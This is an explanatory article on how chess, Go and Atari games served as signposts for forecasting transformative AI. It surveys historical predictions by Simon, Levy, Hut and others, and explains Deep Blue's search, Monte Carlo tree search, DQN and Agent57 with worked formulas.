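# Go and other games as signposts for transformative AI, and the practice of naming signposts in advance

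## What is a signpost, and why were games chosen?

A signpost is an observable event that forecasters treat as evidence of how far artificial intelligence (AI) still is from having the full range of human abilities. They use signposts because they cannot measure that distance directly. For much of the field's history, the best-known signposts were games, first chess and later Atari video games and the East Asian board game Go.

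In January 2016 Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, the European champion Fan Hui, by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that no program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, said that month that the result was a sign that little time might remain, and that IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997 had not been such a sign. Both programs beat strong human players at old and difficult board games, so treating the two results differently needs a reason.

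### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A single system that could keep a company's accounts and also design its products would be a candidate, but AlphaGo was not, because it could only play Go. Definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, in many different fields.

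Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and added a more detailed test. AI would pass if, for roughly what it costs to employ people, it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. It would also pass if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. So a system could be transformative without being AGI, for instance by greatly speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at everything else. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most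 people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

A timeline is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky gave part of one in May 2016, when he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. A timeline means little unless it defines what is supposed to arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later.

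A signpost is an observable event that a forecaster treats as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Yudkowsky treated the Go result as one. More recent signposts tend to involve useful work. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what would considerably change their minds about AI taking over AI research. Coding ability came up eight times, and one participant wanted to see a system write 10,000 lines of code, all correct.

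A threshold prediction is a forecast that AI will, or will not, pass a stated level of performance by a stated date. Lee Sedol was among the world's top three Go players when he played AlphaGo in March 2016. Before the match, he predicted that he would win five games to none or, on a bad day, four to one, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. He lost. A prediction like Lee's can turn out plainly wrong, but making it doesn't commit anyone to a view about AGI, so his mistake about one program's Go doesn't show that he was wrong about anything else.

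A pre-specified list is a limited set of signposts that someone writes down before any of them has happened. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed such a list of three: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversational systems that can answer complex queries.

### What made games attractive

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained why a researcher might start with a game. He conceded that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would open the way to harder problems of the same general kind, such as translating between languages. Chess was the right place to begin because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, its pieces and squares suit a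 digital computer, and people generally believed that playing it well took thought. Translation has only the last of these advantages. Two competent judges can disagree about which of two translations is better, and no rule settles the matter the way checkmate settles a chess game.

Large numbers of people have also spent their lives on chess and Go, and their clubs and federations rank them, so researchers can measure programs against human opponents without inventing a standard. Go players start at about 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move up through seven amateur grades called dan and nine professional ones. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses these ranks to date the progress of machines. The first Go program appeared in 1968. By 1987 programs probably played better than human beginners, and in 2017 they passed the best human players,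 so going from beginner to champion took them at least thirty years. The early evidence is weak because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

For finer comparisons players use the Elo rating, a score for playing strength in which the difference between two players gives their expected results against each other. If one player leads another by D points, the standard formula for the leader's expected score per game is

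E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 400 points this gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player should collect about 91 points from 100 games. A lead of 230 points gives 79%, which Silver and colleagues equate to roughly one amateur dan on an online Go server. Equal players have a lead of zero and an expected score of one half.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the pool, and the scale has no top. A program can keep gaining points after it has passed every human. Ratings are convenient for forecasters, who can plot those of the best programs year by year and judge whether a new result is early, late or about on schedule. A rating doesn't show how a program wins or whether its method would work on anything else.

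### Chess, Go and Atari

A program that plays chess or Go has to look ahead, and the work multiplies with each turn. In a typical chess position, a player has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. One move by each side gives roughly 1,200 continuations, and two moves by each side give 1.5 million. Go has simpler rules. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. Stones stay where they are placed unless captured. But a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so one move by each side gives 62,500 continuations, and two moves by each side give 3.9 billion.

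No computer can search every possible line of play in chess or Go. Scientific American puts the number of lines at about 10^123 for chess and 10^360 for Go, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Shannon, using slightly lower figures for chess, calculated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Since chess is already far too large to search completely, size alone does not explain why chess programs reached champion strength so much earlier than Go programs.

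The difference lies in how a program scores the positions it has reached when it stops looking ahead. For chess, Shannon could write a rough formula in a few lines. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total. The formula misleads in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single turn, so the program must search on until the position settles. With that correction, the program can use the formula to choose between moves.

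Nobody had a comparable formula for Go. All the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear until many moves later. Strong players judge by shape, calling formations "light" or "heavy" and speaking of *aji*, the latent possibilities in a position. Programmers found such ideas much harder to express in code than the rules. Silver and colleagues note that position scoring had produced superhuman programs in chess, checkers and Othello, but that people believed it was intractable in Go.

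A strong Go program could therefore be a better signpost than a strong chess program. Programmers can give a chess program judgement by assigning values to the pieces, but those values are useless outside chess. A strong Go program would presumably have to get its judgement some other way, which might also work outside Go.

The Atari games test for breadth directly. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects a program to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels, up to 60 times a second. It outputs one of 18 joystick actions, which combine nine stick positions, including the centre, with the button pressed or not. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. This setup is the same for every game, and nobody has to tell the program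 which pixels are the spaceship or what the aim is. The software can also run a game a hundred times faster than the console did, which helps programs that learn by trial and error.

Bellemare and colleagues wanted many games because they thought a handful of test problems could never establish general competence. Researchers end up fitting their methods to the problems they have. To guard against this, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own programs on five games and then tested them on fifty others drawn at random. One method did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest. Chess and Go lack this safeguard because each is a single problem that a team can spend years on.

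### Three uses of a signpost

People name signposts for three purposes, and an event can serve one of them well and another badly.

The most obvious purpose of a signpost is to help estimate when AGI will arrive. An event can do this only if it is more likely when AGI is close than when it is far off. Someone who always expected a champion Go program to arrive decades before AGI learns little about AGI's timing from seeing one, however well it plays.

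Shannon saw chess as a test of a theory. A good chess program, he wrote, would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. The date doesn't matter to such a test. If someone holds that a Go master's intuition depends on something no machine can have, AlphaGo's victory counts against that belief, and would have counted against it equally in 1980. The weakness of such tests is that people can always take Shannon's second option and decide afterwards that the game never needed real thought. Yudkowsky used AlphaGo both to test a theory and to judge timing, since he drew a conclusion about how complicated human intelligence is and, from that, a conclusion about time.

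Planners use signposts to decide when to act. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) developed a method for the US Army in which planners identify the assumptions behind a plan, pick out those that could fail, and choose for each an event that would show it failing. Dewar's later book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a dinner on a restaurant's patio. The plan assumes good weather, and the signpost is a forecast of rain that morning, which would lead the diners to move the table indoors or choose another day.

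In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) applied the idea to AI. They proposed asking experts which milestones lead to which others, so that governments could watch for the early ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers of this sort: AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either appeared, a government whose plans assume a long timeline would have to revise them.

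A signpost for action must be hard to dispute and come early enough to leave time to respond. Dewar, Builder and colleagues thought the fundamental difficulty was making signposts hard to dispute. Games meet that requirement easily. Nobody disputed that Fan Hui had lost, for example. But few organisations had plans that depended on humans remaining better than machines at Go, whereas many have plans that depend on humans doing most AI research. By the time that assumption visibly fails, they may have little time left to change course.

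## What was a chess or Go champion program expected to prove?

Early AI researchers expected a champion chess program to show that they understood thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, claimed in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". When a program beat the world champion in 1997, most commentators concluded only that chess needed less thought than people had supposed. Some named Go as the better test.

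### Forecasts of a chess champion

Simon gave the best-known forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He spoke for Newell as well, and they published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk's four predictions. Simon predicted that within ten years, by November 1967, "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that by the same date a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true in May 1997, almost thirty years late.

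Simon and Newell were confident because they believed they had the beginnings of a theory of how people solve problems that have no systematic method of solution, by using rules of thumb to pick out the promising options. Programs could follow the same rules, and "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems that people do. They expected the theory to produce a chess champion early on and AGI later. Simon admitted in the talk that very few working examples existed. Their own chess program needed more than an hour for each move, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine.

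The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's forecasts within months. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, he mockingly advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, took him to be calling their forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman's joke has some logic to it, because a single success refutes the claim that a machine will never do something, whereas someone who predicts that it will happen soon can always say that it has only been delayed.

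The next famous forecast led to a bet. In August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a professor of AI at Stanford, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. In his 2016 HuffPost piece *The Games Computers Play*, Levy recalled that the stake was more than half his yearly salary.

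Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy explaining that for nine years he saw no point in playing a formal match because no program was good enough. In December 1977 he beat the Soviet program Kaissa. In August 1978, in Toronto, he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3.5 points to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. He then won a second bet, covering five more years. Not long afterwards he published an article correctly predicting that 1997 would be the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion.

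Levy was forecasting playing strength, which rose steadily. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with faster hardware accounting for perhaps half of the gain. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,800 in the 1990s. At 50 points a year, programs would close that 800-point gap in 16 years, by 1996. Yet a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

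Levy's bets were threshold predictions, and he attached no claim about general intelligence to them. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a very strong claim about it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He allowed that some programs might beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and one might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He thought that play at this level needed real intelligence, which in turn needed the ability to step outside a system and look at it as a whole. He called his answer a speculation and gave no date. If he had been right, a champion chess program would have been a perfect signpost, since nobody could have built one before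 AGI.

McCarthy saw a different use for chess, which he liked to call the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) credited the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod and dated it to about 1966. Geneticists study fruit flies because a generation takes two weeks to breed and thousands fit in a bottle, not because they want better flies. On this view, what researchers learn while writing chess programs matters much more than the date on which a program beats the champion.

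By 1989 McCarthy thought that chess had failed in this role. He complained that the programmers were mostly sportsmen or businessmen, with little interest in publishing how they got their results. As an example of what they were missing, he cited an endgame position that the computer scientist Hans Berliner had used in 1974 to show that programs needed a global strategy. A person solves it by planning to walk the king around a wall of pawns and capture one from the side. McCarthy asked entrants in the 1989 world computer championship to try the position on their programs. All the programs solved it within twenty seconds by searching through enormous numbers of moves, without the global strategy Berliner had thought they needed.

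### How Deep Blue won

Chess programs search on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. Shannon illustrated this with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, then finds the worst score that each of White's moves could lead to. These were +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first of the three. A program can apply the same rule to longer sequences, and a faster machine can look further ahead in the time allowed.

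IBM's Deep Blue was extremely fast. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a computer with 30 processors controlling 480 chips that the team had designed only for chess. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few moves to the chips. Each chip contained an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, matching the squares of a chessboard, and could examine at least 2 million positions a second. The whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. In three minutes it could check every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, six by each side, and it followed forcing sequences further.

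Deep Blue's formula for scoring positions was also far more detailed than Shannon's. It used more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king and whether a piece was trapped, each with an adjustable weight. An earlier version of the machine had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in February 1996. The team decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the formula. They added features to correct mistakes they had seen in the games against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also more than doubled the number of chips. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5.

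Deep Blue is the standard example of a narrow method, a technique that relies on features peculiar to one task and carries over little to others. Circuits that generate bishop moves are no help with translation. Deep Blue couldn't even answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever stand on a white one, as the computer scientist Davis pointed out after the 1996 match.

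In *AI as Sport*, published a month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. This would have produced some science, but mainly very fast flies. He listed three things human players do that the champion programs largely did not: they discard most moves without examining them, reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions to think about separately. To show why dividing the board matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as before, but existing programs could not search deeply enough to cope.

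Chess lost its standing as a signpost because of how Deep Blue won. People had expected a champion program to mean a great deal because they assumed that only something like thinking could produce one. Once IBM had shown another way, a chess victory no longer implied much about any other ability. An essay in the Washington Examiner disagreed, arguing that the second game of the 1997 match was a real warning because grandmasters watching it would have taken the machine for a great human player. Deep Blue's moves did resemble a great player's, but it found them in a way that no human could.

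### Who moved the goalposts?

Defenders of AI often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by dropping a test of intelligence once a machine passes it. Checking this charge requires comparing what the same person said before and after. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a newspaper report from February 1996, is useful because it gathered reactions from several people with known views. Deep Blue had just lost its first match to Kasparov but had won the opening game, and many of them thought that was enough to settle the matter.

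Hofstadter openly changed his criterion. "I used to think chess required thought", he told the reporter, and now he realised that it didn't. In 1979 he had placed chess among creative pursuits such as music and literature. In 1996 he ranked it below them and said he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. He was right to give up the claim that championship chess requires general intelligence, because a machine without it was close to beating everyone. But the mistake should also have made him less sure that he could tell which other activities, especially music, do require it.

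Hofstadter also had a separate objection that a victory could not have answered. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *The man who would teach machines to think*. He wanted to know how Kasparov sees a chessboard, and Deep Blue's success did not help explain that.

Simon kept his criterion. He conceded that he had been wrong about the date and about how programs would win, which he had expected them to do by searching selectively rather than by brute force. Still, he said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program could discard useless possibilities as a person does. If anyone made the goal easier to reach, it was Simon, since he and Newell had expected in 1957 that the champion would come out of a theory of human problem solving, and a machine that examines 100 million positions a second is poor evidence for such a theory.

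The philosopher John Searle had never accepted chess as a test. He had long argued that machines cannot think, and he considered a better chess machine no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than people. He said human intelligence required consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. No game result could have changed his mind, so he can't be accused of changing his standard after a program won, but he hadn't proposed a test of his own either.

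McCarthy had not treated the championship as proof of intelligence, and he had criticised the direction of computer chess eight years before Kasparov lost. But he thought chess programs were evidence against the belief of some philosophers that machine intelligence was impossible in principle. Monroe Newborn, who had written chess programs since the 1960s, argued that programs like Deep Blue were thinking, according to a Stanford University notice for an October 1997 symposium.

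So the charge fits Hofstadter and hardly anyone else in this group. Public opinion did shift, but largely because reporters in the 1990s were asking different people from those who had expected much from chess in the 1950s. Now that machines had crossed this line, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?" He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

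### Go takes over

More than thirty years before a computer beat the world chess champion, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) wrote in *The Mystery of Go*, a New Scientist article, that it would be "even more difficult" to program a computer to play a reasonable game of Go than of chess. He too blamed the vague judgements by which strong players choose their moves. Programmers would have to turn these into numbers or else "design a learning programme". Good was right that Go would be harder, but he gave no date and did not say that a strong Go program would be generally intelligent.

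In 1989, before a program had beaten the world chess champion, McCarthy named Go as another possible fruit fly for AI research. He estimated that the best Go program was twenty levels below the human champion, while the best chess program was three levels below. A Go program would have to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each group separately, an ability that chess programmers had managed to do without.

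Go became a popular signpost within three months of Kasparov's defeat. On 29 July 1997, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* said, in the newspaper's own words, that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The famous forecast in the same article came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study who enjoyed Go. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", he said, and perhaps longer. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

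That fact showed how weak programs were in 1997, but Hut didn't say how fast they were improving. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later. In a 2016 Deccan Herald piece, *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, the earlier article's author called Hut's view the prevailing wisdom of its time.

The case for Go as a signpost rested on an argument from David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs. He called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and concluded that a program would have to "play smart like a person". His program recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and used them to narrow roughly 200 legal moves to five or ten. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a program might use some other method that is neither brute force nor anything like human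 thought. Hofstadter had made much the same mistake about chess.

*Forget chess*, from the chess publication ChessBase, reported a suggestion that Go might be the fruit fly for studying intuition, as chess had been for logic. It said programmers were far more likely to find a number-crunching solution first, because that had happened in chess.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a way to judge Go positions without a formula. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, named it Monte Carlo tree search, after the casino, because it relies on chance. The program judges a position by playing the game to the end many times with largely random moves. One of these games, called a playout, provides almost no evidence, but if Black wins 600 of 1,000 playouts from one position and 450 of 1,000 from another, the first is probably better for Black. The winner of a finished game is easy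 to determine, so the program never has to judge whether an unfinished group of stones will survive.

Random play alone would overrate a move that has one strong reply, since a random opponent would usually miss the reply. The program therefore keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, with the number of playouts and wins for each, and repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves down the tree.
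2. When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. It plays a random game from there to the end.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move along the path.

When its time runs out, it usually plays the move that it has tried most often.

The first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that have had little testing. A common rule chooses the move with the highest value of

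w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where w is the number of wins in the move's n playouts, N is the number of playouts from the position as a whole, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first part is the move's win rate. The second part is large when the move has had few playouts. Suppose that a position has had 100 playouts, that move A has won 48 of 80 and move B has won 10 of 20, and that c is 1. A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries B next, although B has the worse record, because 20 playouts are too few to dismiss it. If B goes on losing, its score drops and the program returns to A. In this way the playouts gradually concentrate on the best moves for both sides.

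Programs of this kind became stronger with more computing power. In the tests Grace collected, doubling the number of playouts added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, which gave a program roughly a 65% chance of beating a copy with half the computing power. Each further doubling added less. Zen, a leading program, rose by close to one dan a year on an online server between 2009 and 2013.

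In 1997 John Tromp, a Go programmer and strong amateur player, bet fellow programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. He won the bet just before the deadline by beating the program The Many Faces of Go four games to none. Little more than a year later he lost to another program, Zen, by three games to one.

Monte Carlo tree search is easier to apply to other games than Deep Blue's chips were, since it needs only the rules and a way to tell who has won. But it depends on playing out vast numbers of games, which no human player does. ChessBase, which expected number-crunching, was more nearly right than Fotland, who expected a program that played like a person.

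### The forecasts of 2014

In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a head start of four stones. Two months later the magazine Wired asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. He guessed maybe ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that year that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at that rate they might beat the world champion in "about a decade". Levy had been saying since the 1990s that it would take until about 2035.

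AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. The table sets the dated forecasts beside the results.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion by 1967 | 1997 |
| Levy | 1968 | No computer beats him at chess by August 1978 | Correct |
| Levy | 1980s | Program first beats a reigning chess champion in 1997 | Correct |
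| Hut | 1997 | Computer beats humans at Go in about 2097 or later | 2016–17 |
| Tromp | 1997 | No program beats him at Go by the end of 2010 | Correct |
| Levy | 1990s onwards | Program reaches champion level at Go in about 2035 | 2016–17 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Program beats a top professional at Go in about 2024 | 2016–17 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Program beats the Go champion in about 2024, at the current rate | 2016–17 |

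Simon and Newell expected success in chess far too early, while all four people who missed on Go expected it too late. Levy had an excellent record in chess and a poor one in Go, so general skill at forecasting can't explain the difference. He wrote in HuffPost that he chose 2035 because Go experts could not put their knowledge into words, and he did not see how programmers could make rapid progress without getting that knowledge from them. He had not allowed for a program that learned it from records of games, although in 1965 Good had mentioned a learning program as one of the two options.

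## What did learning to play Atari games show?

The claim about Atari games was that one learning method could learn dozens of different games without programmers adapting it to each, whereas in Go a program had to beat the best humans at a single game. DeepMind set a modest human standard for Atari, comparing its programs with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours rather than with champions. Even so, Yudkowsky called the Atari result "a previous real sign" in January 2016.

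The games were well suited to testing breadth because they range from shooting and boxing to driving and mazes. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) also pointed out that researchers could not have shaped the tests to suit their own methods, because an independent party had developed the games.

### How the deep Q-network learns

DeepMind named its system the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the first version. DQN combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, with a neural network, a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives useful answers.

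The program turns each screen image grey, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and feeds the network the last four images together, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. From these 28,224 numbers, the network estimates how many points the program will collect from then on if it takes each available joystick action and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. All its actions are random at the start of training, and about one in ten is still random later, so it keeps trying actions with low estimates.

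Nobody gives the network correct values to copy. The program calculates a target from what happens next:

target = r + γ × (highest value of any action on the next screen),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that in Pong, a table tennis game, the network gives moving up a value of 0.50. The program moves up and scores nothing, but the best action on the next screen has a value of 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, so the program adjusts the weights to raise its estimate for moving up. After millions of such corrections, the moves that lead up to a point have high values too. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Mnih and colleagues saw the estimate jump when an enemy appeared, peak as a torpedo was about to hit it, and then fall back.

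Learning from moves in the order they happen works badly. Successive screens are nearly identical, and a program that favours moving left mostly sees what happens on the left, so it can get stuck in a bad habit. DQN therefore stores its last million moves, each with its reward and the screens before and after, and trains on random samples of 32. This is called experience replay. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, that DQN performed far worse without it.

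Some Atari games award points in ones and others in thousands. To make the same settings work for all of them, DeepMind counted every gain during training as +1 and every loss as −1. The drawback is that the program can't distinguish a large gain from a small one.

### From seven games to forty-nine

The 2013 version played seven games. Researchers usually compare results across games with a human-normalised score,

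100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which is 0 for random play and 100 for play at the human's level. Applied to the scores that Mnih and colleagues published, it gives these results:

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
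| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN's average is 143%, but it beat the human in only three games. Its large lead in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, offsets its poor scores in other games. Mnih and colleagues thought the bottom three games were harder because they require a strategy that extends over a long time.

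In February 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*, under a title that claimed "human-level control". According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of the games and performed at over 75% of the tester's level in more than half of the 49. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced behind it and knocked out bricks from the back.

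Kumaran and Hassabis described DQN as a "general purpose learning agent". DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but it trained a new network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. DQN was still very different from Deep Blue, because its training method was general and DeepMind only had to run it again to add a game.

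### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of ladders and traps. DQN scored zero, according to *Nature DQN*, Papernotes' guide to the 2015 article. The game gives rewards too rarely for DQN to learn from them. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains that in games like this a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points.

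DQN can find its first reward only by making random moves. If a reward required ten particular actions in a row, a program choosing at random among 18 actions would have one chance in 18^10, or about 3.6 trillion, of producing them. In the real game, many different routes lead to the first reward, which improves the odds, but they are much longer than ten actions. Until the program finds a reward, r is always zero in the formula for the target, and the network has no way to learn which actions are good.

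Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, reduced the exploration problem by starting the program from positions that human players had reached. The program did substantially better, but people had done much of the exploring for it.

DeepMind's later systems instead earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One of them, Never Give Up, compared what it saw with its memory of the current game and with its experience of all earlier games, and tried to maximise

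points + β × novelty bonus.

Never Give Up explores when β is high and plays only for points when β is zero. The system learned 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and γ, but spent equal time on each, even those that were useless for the game. The bonus could also hurt its play. In Surround, trapping the opponent's snake scores a point but returns the player to the starting position, while wandering keeps producing new positions, so the bonus favored wandering. Never Give Up played no better there than a random program.

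In 2020, DeepMind introduced Agent57, which added a controller that tracked which of the 32 ways of playing had recently scored best and used that one more often. Agent57 also estimated points and bonuses with separate networks, so that a large bonus could not distort the estimate of points. It was the first system of its kind to beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge.

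The last game Agent57 mastered was Skiing, which adds a five-second penalty for each missed gate but gives the reward only at the end of the run. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.99^1000 of its value, or about 0.00004, compared with about 90% when γ is 0.9999. The higher setting made learning unstable in many other games, but Agent57's controller could use it for Skiing without using it in those games.

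When judging a system's breadth, its worst results matter more than its average. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, averaged 5,662% of the human baseline, compared with 4,766% for Agent57. But MuZero beat the baseline in only 51 games, and in Venture it did no better than random play.

### How much practice did machines need?

Agent57 needed far more practice than people do. It passed the human baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about two years and eight months of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The tester who set the human baseline had practised for two hours, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the baseline might understate what people can do. *GDI* (2021) points out that people can set Atari world records after a few years, or even months, of practice.

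Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) say in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* that people need a few minutes to learn to play a new game competently, while systems like DQN need tens or hundreds of hours. One reason is that people already know a great deal when they start, such as that ladders are for climbing. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) tested this by changing a game's appearance so that players could no longer rely on such knowledge. The time they took to finish rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. That is still far less than hundreds of hours, so either people were using other knowledge that the changes left intact or they also learn more efficiently.

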